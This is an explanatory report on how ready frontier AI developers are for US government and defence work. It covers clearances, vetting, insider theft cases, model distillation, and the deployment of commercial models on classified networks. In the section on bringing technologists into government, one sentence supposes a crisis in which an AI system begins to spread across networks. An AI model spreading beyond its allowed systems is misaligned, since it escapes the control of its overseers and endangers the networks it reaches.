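# Security readiness of AI companies for government and defence work

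## What security readiness means and what it protects

Security readiness is a company's ability to protect the government information entrusted to it, and its own sensitive technology, to the standard the threat requires. It has become pressing for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments now buy their most advanced AI from frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies built products for the public and other businesses before they took on defence and intelligence customers.

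The definition contains two aims that people often confuse. The first is to keep the government's secrets safe inside a company, such as the secret documents an engineer may have to see when adapting a model for an intelligence agency. The second is to keep the company's own models and methods safe from foreign states, whether or not the company has ever worked for a government. The government owns its secrets and can attach rules before handing them over, but it has much less say in how a company guards its models, because they are private property.

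### Government secrets and company secrets

Classified information is information that the US government has formally marked as needing protection for national security. It has three levels (confidential, secret and top secret), based on how much damage a leak could do, and only people with a matching clearance and a need to know may see it. Controlled unclassified information is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires its holders to protect. Technical drawings of a weapon part are a typical example.

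The US National Industrial Security Program binds contractors that hold classified information, and a clause in the US defence procurement rules sets cybersecurity requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, includes both in a comparison of US security regimes.

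The company's most valuable asset is usually its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts these numbers over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips and produces a very large file. Anyone who copies that file has the model without paying for the training. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the security company Irregular, RAND and others, puts the research investment behind such weights in the billions of dollars and warns that one compromised insider could steal years of work in minutes. Training data, code, chip designs and unpublished techniques also need protection, because a rival who has them can build a similar model sooner.

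The classification system covers information that the government owns, produces or controls. It usually doesn't cover model weights that a company trains with its own money for the commercial market, even if an adversary would want them. A company could therefore follow every rule on classified and controlled information and still keep its weights on a poorly secured server.

### The US agencies involved

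Several US bodies share the work. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon) has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads AI adoption across the department, and its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency investigates people who need clearances and oversees the companies that hold classified information. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators of essential services defend their networks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, runs an AI Security Center that publishes guidance on defending AI systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, tests advanced AI models.

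The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency is clearly responsible for overseeing the protection of state secrets inside companies, but responsibility for protecting the companies' own technology is more scattered. The United States has long experience of deterring attacks in other fields, but Gekker and colleagues found no office in charge of extending deterrence to the theft or sabotage of AI, and no clear government commitment about how it would respond to such an attack.

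In a September 2026 warning, the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that six China-based firms had carried out large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the main American model families, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training a new model on the answers of an existing one, so that the new model picks up some of the old one's abilities without anyone stealing a file.

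Unauthorised use of a model is less serious than theft of its weights, because the developer can cancel an access key but can't recall a stolen copy. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key to Anthropic's models. For roughly two weeks, the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. It reported that nobody had taken weights or reached customer data.

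### Google's cloud contract and its stolen trade secrets

Google's record in 2022 and 2023 shows how much the two aims can differ. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to share a $9 billion contract for its cloud computing network, as Copp and O'Brien (2022) reported. The contract covered unclassified, secret and top secret data, as the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, stressed at the briefing recorded by the US Department of Defense. Google's selection shows that the Pentagon was prepared to consider it for holding classified data, but does not prove that Google already had permission to hold data at every one of those levels.

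During the same months, a Google software engineer, Linwei Ding, was copying the company's own secrets. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a press release of January 2026. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, software that lets the chips communicate, and software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training large models. While still working at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one company in China and then began founding another. He told potential investors that he could reproduce and adapt Google's supercomputer technology. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

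Everything the prosecutors listed belonged to Google, so rules for handling state secrets would not have covered it. A government inspector checking how Google handled Pentagon data could have found nothing wrong while the copying went on.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The theft counts stood. Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year in prison less a day and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Gekker and colleagues cite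 the January verdict as an example of foreign states seeking American AI through insiders. After the judge's ruling, the case supports only the narrower claim that an employee with commercial motives took the designs of an AI supercomputer out of one of the world's richest technology companies, by a route that an agent working for a state could also have used.

Companies with long experience of defence work can still suffer this kind of loss. The US Department of Justice reported that Chenguang Gong, a former engineer at a Southern California company, was sentenced to 46 months in prison. Gong had transferred more than 3,600 files from the company, whose technology was meant to help the US government detect nuclear missile launches and track hypersonic missiles.

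Recent evidence suggests that the leading AI developers remain exposed to state-backed hackers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below the third of five levels on RAND's scale of protection for model weights. That is enough to stop criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below the third level. Anthropic disputes the account, saying RAND had no access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not confirm the report. The exact rating is therefore uncertain, but the exposure is less so, because Anthropic itself wrote in an August risk report that its safeguards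 did not cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer met that standard.

### Defence contractors and AI developers

A traditional defence contractor such as Lockheed Martin sells mainly to governments. The Pentagon pays for much of the development, so it can write security requirements into a project from the start. Gekker and colleagues doubt that the partnerships built on this arrangement will carry over easily to AI, where a few private companies develop the technology themselves. By the time a defence ministry becomes a customer, the model already exists and millions of other people may be using it.

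Contractors and AI developers also differ in their workforces. Contractors hire mostly citizens whom the government can clear, and their staff expect to have their finances and foreign contacts examined. AI developers recruit researchers from all over the world, and a standard commercial check covers little more than criminal records and past employment. Tighter vetting can slow research and drive away the people a developer most wants to hire. Many of those people come from universities, where careers depend on publishing, and the field still shares much of its work. Some developers even release their models' weights for anyone to download, which leaves nothing secret in those models to protect.

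The way AI companies are funded can also make it harder for them to qualify for secret work. A company that wants such work must satisfy the government about foreign ownership, control or influence, meaning foreign investment, board seats or other ties that could give outsiders power over it. Established contractors have organised themselves around this requirement for decades. AI developers need enormous sums for chips and data centres, and have raised them from venture funds, large technology companies and, in some cases, the investment funds of Gulf states.

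A major weapons programme can take more than a decade, while the leading AI developers release new models every few months. Mitch and colleagues argue that in such a race companies may come to see security as an expense that slows them down, and that a developer which believes its rivals are skimping on security has a reason to do the same. They point to former employees who described a lax attitude to safety and security at leading developers. They also give the opposing case that these companies have strong commercial reasons to protect their property, that several have published security commitments, and that they have the money and engineers to keep them. Both arguments can be partly right. A company gains from preventing losses it would bear itself, but if a foreign state steals a model with military uses, much of the harm falls on other people, and no customer pays the company to prevent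 it.

The contrast is between types of company, and some companies belong partly to both. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle sell to consumers or ordinary businesses and also share the Pentagon's cloud contract.

### What experts would do first

Gekker and colleagues tried to rank the outstanding work by priority, drawing on more than 20 experts. Five of the 30 people they invited gave scoping interviews of about an hour, which helped the researchers draft a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then met in a workshop, where they added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated, in separate interviews, how much effort each project would take. Finally, two researchers searched public sources for work already under way.

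The scoring gives great weight to enthusiasm. The researchers converted the marks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, so a single top mark counts for as much as ten marks of 4. If three raters out of ten give a project a 5 and the other seven give it a 4, it scores 37. A second measure, cost-effectiveness, follows from the formula

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

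The added 1 stands for the new project. If three efforts are already under way, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of the value.

Five of the scored projects directly concern relations between AI developers and government. The last column shows the spread of the raters' original marks. A higher number means more disagreement, and the average across all 68 projects was 0.89.

| Project | Importance (rank) | Cost-effectiveness (rank) | Spread |
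|---|---|---|---|
| Government shares intelligence on threats with AI developers | 46.75 (2nd) | 0.14 (outside top ten) | 0.67 |
| Public-private partnerships for large security investments | 38.50 (6th) | 0.17 (outside top ten) | 0.75 |
| A body for sharing information across industry and government | 37.89 (7th) | 0.08 (outside top ten) | 1.00 |
| Protocols for reporting AI security incidents | 32.50 (outside top ten) | 0.59 (7th) | 0.86 |
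| Government background checks for sensitive staff | 24.20 (outside top ten) | 0.48 (11th) | 1.13 |

A national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI scored highest for importance, at 46.89, but its lead over intelligence sharing is far too small to be meaningful with a panel of this size. The published lists combine the three sharing projects into one, which ranks second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Staff vetting scored eleventh for cost-effectiveness but appears tenth, because it was added to restore the balance between the two lists after the merger. Auditing protocols, which had scored second, appear only on the importance list.

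Intelligence sharing and partnerships thus came out as important, fairly uncontroversial and hard to bring about. Irregular likewise observes in *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), its announcement of the agenda, that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out. The panel disagreed more about vetting. The argument for vetting is that it serves both aims of readiness, because a company without vetted staff can neither bid for classified contracts nor read the classified intelligence that might reveal who is trying to steal its models.

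Some of the authors disclose that they stand to gain from the agenda. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells security testing, assessment and auditing to AI developers and governments. Lahav and Nevo co-founded the company and own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The disclosure lists public-private partnerships, security standards, auditing and expert attack-testing as recommendations that could enlarge Irregular's market. It does not list information sharing or staff vetting, so the conflict bears most directly on the finding that ranked partnerships sixth. RAND gave its independent reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to check both the method and the recommendations for bias towards the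 authors' interests. The review could not make up for the small size of the panel, which the researchers recruited largely through their own professional networks.

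## Clearing companies and their staff for secret work

An AI company cannot hold classified US information, or send an engineer to a meeting where officials discuss it, until the government has cleared both the company and the engineer. These rules are part of the National Industrial Security Program, which a 1993 executive order created to replace agencies' separate schemes. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the programme for the Pentagon and 35 other agencies. Its work covers an estimated 90 to 95% of the government's classified contracts, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

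A company needs a facility clearance to have access to classified information. The name is misleading, because the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) looks mainly at who owns and runs the company, and decides separately whether it may store classified material on its premises. An employee needs a personnel clearance, which sets the highest level of classified information that the person may see.

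### How a company gets a facility clearance

A company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, as Jones explains in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a July 2026 guide from the job board ClearedJobs.Net. The sponsor must show that the work requires access to classified information. A contract that requires only background checks or entry to a military base does not qualify.

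When DCSA accepts the sponsorship, it sends the company a welcome email. The company then has 20 days, including weekends, to file its ownership and governance documents, and 45 days, also including weekends, to submit fingerprints and investigation requests for its key managers. DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete. One common mistake is to send a chart of the company's staff instead of a chart of its owners, traced up to whoever controls the ultimate parent.

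DCSA then reviews foreign ownership, control or influence. It assesses whether a foreign interest could direct the company's affairs in a way that might expose secrets or harm the classified work, and considers power that a foreign government could use in future. Some foreign influence is acceptable, but not to a degree inconsistent with the national interest, according to DCSA's *FCL and FOCI Briefing* (2025).

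A company that fails this test can still qualify if it accepts a remedy, and the remedies in the programme's rulebook get stricter as the foreign stake grows:

- A **board resolution** shuts the investor out of classified matters. It suits an investor who holds voting shares but too few to choose a director.
- A **security control agreement** adds cleared American directors from outside the company. It suits an investor who has a board seat but not control.
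- A **special security agreement** lets a controlling foreign owner keep a voice in the business, but can bar the company from the most sensitive categories of information unless the government makes an exception.
- A **proxy agreement or voting trust** transfers the owner's votes to cleared American citizens and leaves the owner with little more than the profits.

A company needs cleared people in three management posts: a senior management official, a facility security officer who runs day-to-day security, and an official who leads the insider threat programme. One person can hold more than one post. Anyone else with power over the company also counts as a key manager, including a silent investor with a veto on the board. DCSA decides which of these people need clearances and which the company may formally exclude from classified matters.

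A cleared company may still be unable to store classified material. About 5,000 cleared facilities, 40% of the total, hold none, and their staff can do classified work only at other organisations' sites. To do secret work at its own site, a company needs a second approval, a suitable room and an authorised computer system. For the most sensitive intelligence, it needs a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room built to resist eavesdropping that the government must accredit. Industry representatives put the wait for facility accreditation at 12 to 18 months, according to the March 2026 minutes of the programme's policy advisory committee (NISPPAC, 2026).

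DCSA publishes no average time for a facility clearance, saying there are too many variables. In its June 2026 strategic plan, DCSA (2026) promised to vet companies and their foreign ties within 14 days of receiving a package in 90% of cases, and within 30 days in the rest. These targets can hardly include investigating a manager who has never held a clearance, since that takes months. They also depend on a new computer system that DCSA promises by the end of fiscal year 2027, but Jones reports that the part that handles facility clearances is not due until fiscal 2028.

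After clearing a company, DCSA is supposed to inspect it every 12 or 18 months. In fiscal 2025, it had 479 staff for its whole industrial security mission and completed 4,634 reviews, reaching about half of the facilities due for one. It also documented 815 security violations that year, most of which involved classified information on an unclassified system. Jones notes that officials told GAO they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many weaknesses for each year a review is delayed. A facility clearance is therefore better evidence about a company's owners than about its daily security practices.

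### How a person gets a clearance

An individual also needs a sponsor, normally an employer with work that requires clearance. The applicant fills in a long online questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers against records and, for higher clearances, interview family, friends, colleagues and neighbours.

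A government adjudicator then decides whether the person is an acceptable risk. The director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, an independent legal body that hears disputes over contractors' clearances, told NISPPAC that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. Over the previous year, the office had reviewed 1,024 draft statements of reasons for refusing or revoking a clearance and rejected 90 as factually or legally wrong.

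The government used to reinvestigate cleared people about every five years. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal, financial and other records alert officials to changes. Jamison (2026) reports in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that DCSA stopped taking requests for periodic reinvestigations in June 2026. Jamison also reports that 948,000 industry employees are under continuous vetting, while the job site ClearanceJobs, covering the same meeting, reports 984,000. Contractors complain that an unresolved alert can delay an employee's move to a new programme for an unpredictable time, even while the employee continues to do trusted work in the old one.

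### How long clearances take and what they cost

In September 2026 a DCSA official gave these average times for industry employees seeking a first clearance, as ClearanceJobs reported:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform, reports much shorter official times. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 40 days for Secret-level investigations and 60 for Top Secret. Those figures leave out the decision stage and the slowest tenth of cases, and they cover all of DCSA's customers, so the totals in the table are a better guide for a company waiting to staff a contract. The totals do not prove that waits have grown since early 2026,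 when ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gave 156 and 227 days, because those figures also left out the slowest tenth.

Older statistics may be unreliable. According to *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*, another ClearedJobs.Net guide, GAO reported in December 2025 that 86% of the government timeliness figures it analysed were inaccurate, and that the errors made the process look faster than it was. In a separate report on vetting, GAO found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance increased from fiscal 2022 to 2025.

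The backlog has also fluctuated. DCSA cut its pending investigations by 56% during 2025, to about 117,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026). The number fell to 98,000 in January 2026, then rose above 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. Part of the rise came from continuous vetting, where alerts that needed investigation tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000. Completed investigations were also waiting for adjudication. In March 2026 DCSA told NISPPAC of a backlog of 3,000 Top Secret-level and 9,000 Secret-level decisions, which hiring more investigators would not by itself have reduced.

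DCSA charges the sponsoring agency $5,890 or $6,240 for a Top Secret-level investigation, depending on whether the agency belongs to the Pentagon. The company pays no fee for either kind of clearance, but it covers the security officer's salary, legal advice, any secure room, and the wages of staff who cannot yet do the jobs they were hired for.

### From contract offer to first classified meeting

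A hypothetical venture-backed start-up has 60 employees. American funds and the founders own most of it, but a Gulf state's investment fund has 8% and a seat on the board. An established defence contractor offers the start-up a subcontract for Top Secret work, adapting a language model for intelligence analysts. Nobody at the start-up has ever held a security clearance.

| Day | Event | Basis for the date |
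|---|---|---|
| 0 | The contractor offers the work and asks DCSA to begin | Starting point |
| 30 | DCSA accepts the sponsorship | Assumption, as no official average exists |
| 50 | The start-up files its ownership chart, foreign-ties form and board documents | 20-day deadline |
| 75 | The chief executive and security officer submit questionnaires and fingerprints | 45-day deadline |
| 298 | Both receive clearances, and the company receives its own | Average investigation and decision (97 + 126 days) |
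| 541 | The first engineers receive clearances | Average total of 243 days |
| 663 to 846 | The start-up opens its own secure room | 12 to 18 months from the facility clearance |

The chief executive could therefore attend a first classified meeting, in the contractor's secure room, about ten months after the offer. The engineers who understand the model could join eight months after that. AI develops so quickly that the model in the offer would probably be out of date by then.

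The table assumes that DCSA sends back no paperwork and that the two sides settle the foreign-ownership remedy while the managers' investigations run. Because the Gulf fund has a board seat but no control, the remedy would probably be a security control agreement. An interim clearance, which lets people start after a first review of their files, could save several months. But under DCSA's handbook, only companies with no unresolved foreign ownership can get an interim facility clearance, so the start-up would have to settle the board-seat issue first. At Secret level, the same calculation puts the first meeting on day 251.

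### Why AI companies find this hard

A company usually cannot carry out a secret contract until it is cleared, which itself requires a contract. The rules ease this problem slightly. A sponsor can put a company forward for clearance while a competition is still open, and a company can usually bid without a clearance if the bidding documents contain no secrets. But an office that needs the work done this year has a strong reason to choose a company that is already cleared. New entrants therefore often have to start as subcontractors, which gives established defence contractors influence over which AI companies get secret work.

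Citizenship is a harder limit, because only US citizens can get clearances and many of the country's leading AI researchers are immigrants, as the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) notes in *Building AI Surge Capacity*. DCSA can grant some non-citizens a limited form of access, but a company cannot staff a project that way. It can instead split the work, with an international team building the general model and a smaller team of citizens adapting it in a classified environment. The citizens then have to solve problems without showing their colleagues the data that caused them.

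The rules on drugs may deter even citizens. Experts told LawAI that some agencies tolerate almost no past use while others overlook use from several years ago, so the same honest answer can lead to different results at different agencies. LawAI expects this to discourage applicants from places such as Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common.

Foreign investment delays clearance even when it does not lead to refusal. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a guide for start-ups from the law firm Cooley, warns that negotiating a remedy lengthens the process. It suggests that founders who may want secret work limit foreign shareholders and choose citizens for key posts from the beginning. A developer that has already raised billions abroad is too late to follow the advice on shareholders. The foreign-ties form also includes a question about agreements with foreign persons, which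 is so broad that contractors told NISPPAC it takes months of internal work to answer. An AI developer that sells access to its models around the world would have many such agreements to consider.

The shortage of secure rooms may be the easiest of these to relieve. A law passed for fiscal 2025 set up a pilot that lets small contractors and universities use a provider's classified systems instead of building their own. Since January 2026, contractors have also been able to approve some of their own storage areas under DCSA's procedures. Sharing suits a start-up that needs a few desks, but it would be less useful to a developer that wants to run a large model on secret data, since that takes a data centre.

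### Proposals for faster clearances

LawAI recommends more investigators, wider use of interim clearances, and shorter look-back periods for drug use by people with critical skills. It also recommends that agencies accept one another's clearance decisions. Transfers within the Pentagon now take up to two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council, but LawAI found that people who move between agencies can wait weeks or months even with a valid clearance.

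DCSA is also turning to automation. In DiMolfetta (2026), *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, one of its officials described using AI to make very small decisions and pass the results to a human. The headline's claim may hold for single steps in the process, but it is hard to reconcile with the 243-day average the agency reported three months later.

An Air Force pilot programme produced a more convincing result, cutting processing times by 60 to 80% for the last step before a cleared person may see compartmented intelligence. A Pentagon official told NISPPAC that this recovered about $100 million a year in lost working time. The programme did not weaken the checks on applicants, whereas interim clearances let people start work before investigators have finished.

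### Vetting the staff who handle model weights

These clearance rules do not cover a researcher who can copy a company's most valuable model but never sees a state secret. Gekker and colleagues list vetting adapted for access to sensitive AI capabilities among their priorities. Other industries offer precedents. US rules require nuclear power companies to check the identity, work history, finances, criminal record and psychological fitness of anyone who gets unescorted access to a plant, though most of those workers never handle a classified document. The FBI also screens people who work with the most dangerous pathogens.

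An AI scheme that followed this pattern would need an act of Congress or a new regulation, because a private employer cannot order a government investigation or search the FBI's files on its own authority. It would also need rules on which staff to cover, who decides, and how a rejected person can appeal.

Privacy is one objection. A clearance questionnaire asks about debts, drugs, relatives and some mental health treatment, and an employer could misuse the answers. A government body could keep the file and tell the company only whether the person passed, but the government would then have intimate records on people who have never asked to work for it.

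Adding the staff of the leading AI developers to the US government's background-investigation files would make those files more attractive to the states that the vetting is meant to keep out. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most background investigations, disclosed that hackers had stolen the records of 21.5 million people, including applicants' spouses and partners, along with 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. US officials attributed the theft to China. From the files, a foreign intelligence service could learn who held clearances and which of them had money troubles or family abroad. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) took over the investigations in 2019 and still uses an older case-processing system, which it plans to retire by the end of fiscal 2027.

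Discrimination law limits what a company can do by itself. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to reject citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. No such requirement reserves access to commercial model weights for citizens. In 2023 the Justice Department sued the rocket company SpaceX for refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum, a practice the company had defended by citing export controls. The department dropped the case in 2025, but the law has not changed. Separate civil rights law forbids discrimination by national origin, and a check that treats relatives in China as a warning sign would fall heavily on Chinese-born researchers. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2022 after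 critics accused it of that kind of bias.

Developers also worry that vetting would slow their work and make recruitment harder. If it took as long as a Top Secret clearance, new hires would wait eight months to start the work they were hired to do, and a rival in the United States or abroad might make them a simpler offer. The best answer is to keep the scheme small, because these objections would be much stronger if it covered every researcher. A company can set up its systems so that only a few dozen people can copy a complete set of weights, then vet those people thoroughly while everyone else works through controlled tools.

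### What vetting would have caught

Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, joined the company in 2019 and began copying files three years later. A check at hiring would probably have found nothing. Continuous vetting might also have missed him, because it looks for changes such as arrests and debts, which secretly working on a start-up in China need not produce. A cleared employee would have had to report foreign travel and certain foreign contacts. That requirement might have deterred Ding or given Google an earlier reason to ask questions, though he could have lied in his reports.

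According to the indictment, Ding pasted material into a notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them, which helped to avoid detection. Another employee scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. Google searched the account's network activity only after learning that Ding had presented as a chief executive at an investor event in Beijing. Closer monitoring of uploads and a badge that only its owner could use would have been more likely to detect this than a longer questionnaire.

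North Korean remote workers are a different problem, which clearance procedures handle well. They apply for technology jobs under stolen or invented American identities, and helpers in the United States keep the company laptops running in their own homes so that the workers appear to be in the country. The security training company KnowBe4 hired one in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check, which came back clean because it examined the real person whose identity the worker had stolen. In June 2025 the Justice Department described a case at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Someone overseas had opened the contractor's files, which included export-controlled technical data.

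Fingerprints and an in-person interview would defeat most of these schemes. The industrial security rules also require employers to see original or certified proof of citizenship. At the May 2025 meeting of the advisory committee, NISPPAC, a participant asked whether an electronic check could replace the paper documents, and the minutes of its March 2026 meeting still listed the question as open. An electronic check would save time, but a thief with the right name and number can pass it, so it would need a reliable link to the person's face or fingerprints.

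The third case is still before the courts. TechSpot reported in October 2026 that the authorities had arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, accusing the engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI has said it saw no sign that anyone reached its model weights. Nobody can say whether vetting would have raised a concern until it is established what happened and why. If the accusation proves true, banning personal electronics and regularly searching for hidden devices, as secure rooms already do, would be more relevant protection than vetting.

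Of the three cases, vetting helps most against impostors and least against a trusted employee whose plans change after hiring. This favours cheap, strict identity checks for all staff, with deeper investigation only for the few who could steal the most.

### Bringing technologists into government

The government sometimes needs a company's experts more than its product. If thieves took a frontier model's weights, or an AI system began to spread across networks, few officials would have the skills to respond. LawAI reviewed hiring law and interviewed practitioners to study how quickly agencies could bring in outsiders for such a crisis, and concluded that even the expedited routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance can add several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence often takes close to a year or more. The government's own recruits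 also wait for clearance, including roughly 250 prospective hires at CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

Each of the three most promising hiring routes has a limitation. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow staff and share the cost with their employer, but not from a for-profit company, which rules out the leading AI developers. An agency can appoint a private-sector expert as a consultant, but the consultant may not do work that regular employees already do. Schedule A allows a wider range of work but no cost-sharing, so the expert may face a steep pay cut.

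LawAI's most ambitious remedy is a national AI reserve corps. Its members would be vetted in advance, keep their ordinary jobs, train together regularly and report for duty in a crisis. The training would have to include some classified work, because a person whose access has been inactive for more than 24 months needs a new clearance. A cheaper option is to sign contracts before a crisis and place orders under them when it comes. Experts told LawAI that placing these orders can take a few weeks. Choosing a supplier from scratch can take up to two years.

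Financial conflicts of interest are another difficulty. Many AI researchers own shares or stock options in their employers, and federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in certain matters that affect their own finances. Few people would sell their shares for a few weeks of public service. These rules mostly don't apply to contractors' employees, which makes contracting quicker but removes a safeguard. LawAI suggests that each agency's ethics lawyers prepare information barriers and case-by-case waivers in advance.

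The US Army has already tried a version of the reserve idea. In June 2025 it swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The Army gave them this senior rank immediately, without the usual training, and expected each to spend roughly 120 hours a year advising on technology and recruitment.

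The four officers' employers had a direct interest in what the Army bought. Palantir was already one of the Army's main software suppliers and signed an agreement with it that summer worth up to $10 billion. Meta was developing a military headset with the weapons company Anduril. Days after the ceremony, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. There is no public evidence that the officers influenced any of these deals, and the Army said it would keep them away from projects that could benefit their companies.

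That promise is easiest to keep for a named contract, because officers can leave the room when it is discussed. It is much harder to apply to the broad advice the Army recruited them to give. An executive who tells generals to buy more commercial software, or to use AI in planning, can help their own company without mentioning any company by name. The conflict-of-interest law has the same weakness. It covers decisions that affect particular parties or a narrow class of them, so general advice on how an army should modernise can fall outside it.

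## Putting commercial AI models on US classified networks

The Pentagon keeps classified data on networks with no connection to the public internet. Officials must approve software, including AI models, before it runs there, even if the engineers who work on it have security clearances. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model available on the military's classified systems. By May the Pentagon had signed agreements with eight other companies.

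### How the models arrived

Claude reached secret systems through two companies that already worked on them, so Anthropic did not need a secret data centre of its own. Under a 2024 deal, Palantir provided the software platform and Amazon Web Services provided the secure cloud, according to German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says Anthropic was the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work. That claim is safest if limited to the military's own networks, because Microsoft had announced an isolated version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies a few months before the deal.

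In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop prototypes. When the Pentagon published OpenAI's award that June, it initially committed just under $2 million.

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial models for unclassified work. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that ChatGPT would follow. In June, OpenAI said the launch would be in "early July", according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). ChatGPT went live on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement, following what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months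 of security testing. xAI's Grok joined the same day.

xAI and OpenAI reached agreements for classified work in late February 2026. In May the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed eight companies: SpaceX (which had taken over xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia. Anthropic was not on the list because of a dispute over how the military could use Claude.

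Some of the eight companies were on contract and others were still settling details, a Pentagon spokesperson said (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026), so the announcement did not mean that eight new models were ready to use. It was unclear which companies already had full authorisation. The Pentagon gave no prices or start dates, and did not reply when DefenseScoop asked for more information (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*).

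At least two of the new models were running on military intelligence software by September. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said then that users of Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence for commanders, had compared new versions of ChatGPT and Grok with Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes his estimate that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models.

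### What the Impact Levels mean

The Pentagon grades cloud systems by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. It has merged Level 1 into Level 2 and Level 3 into Level 4.

| Impact Level | Data it covers | Use for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public and other low-risk unclassified information | |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems | GenAI.mil |
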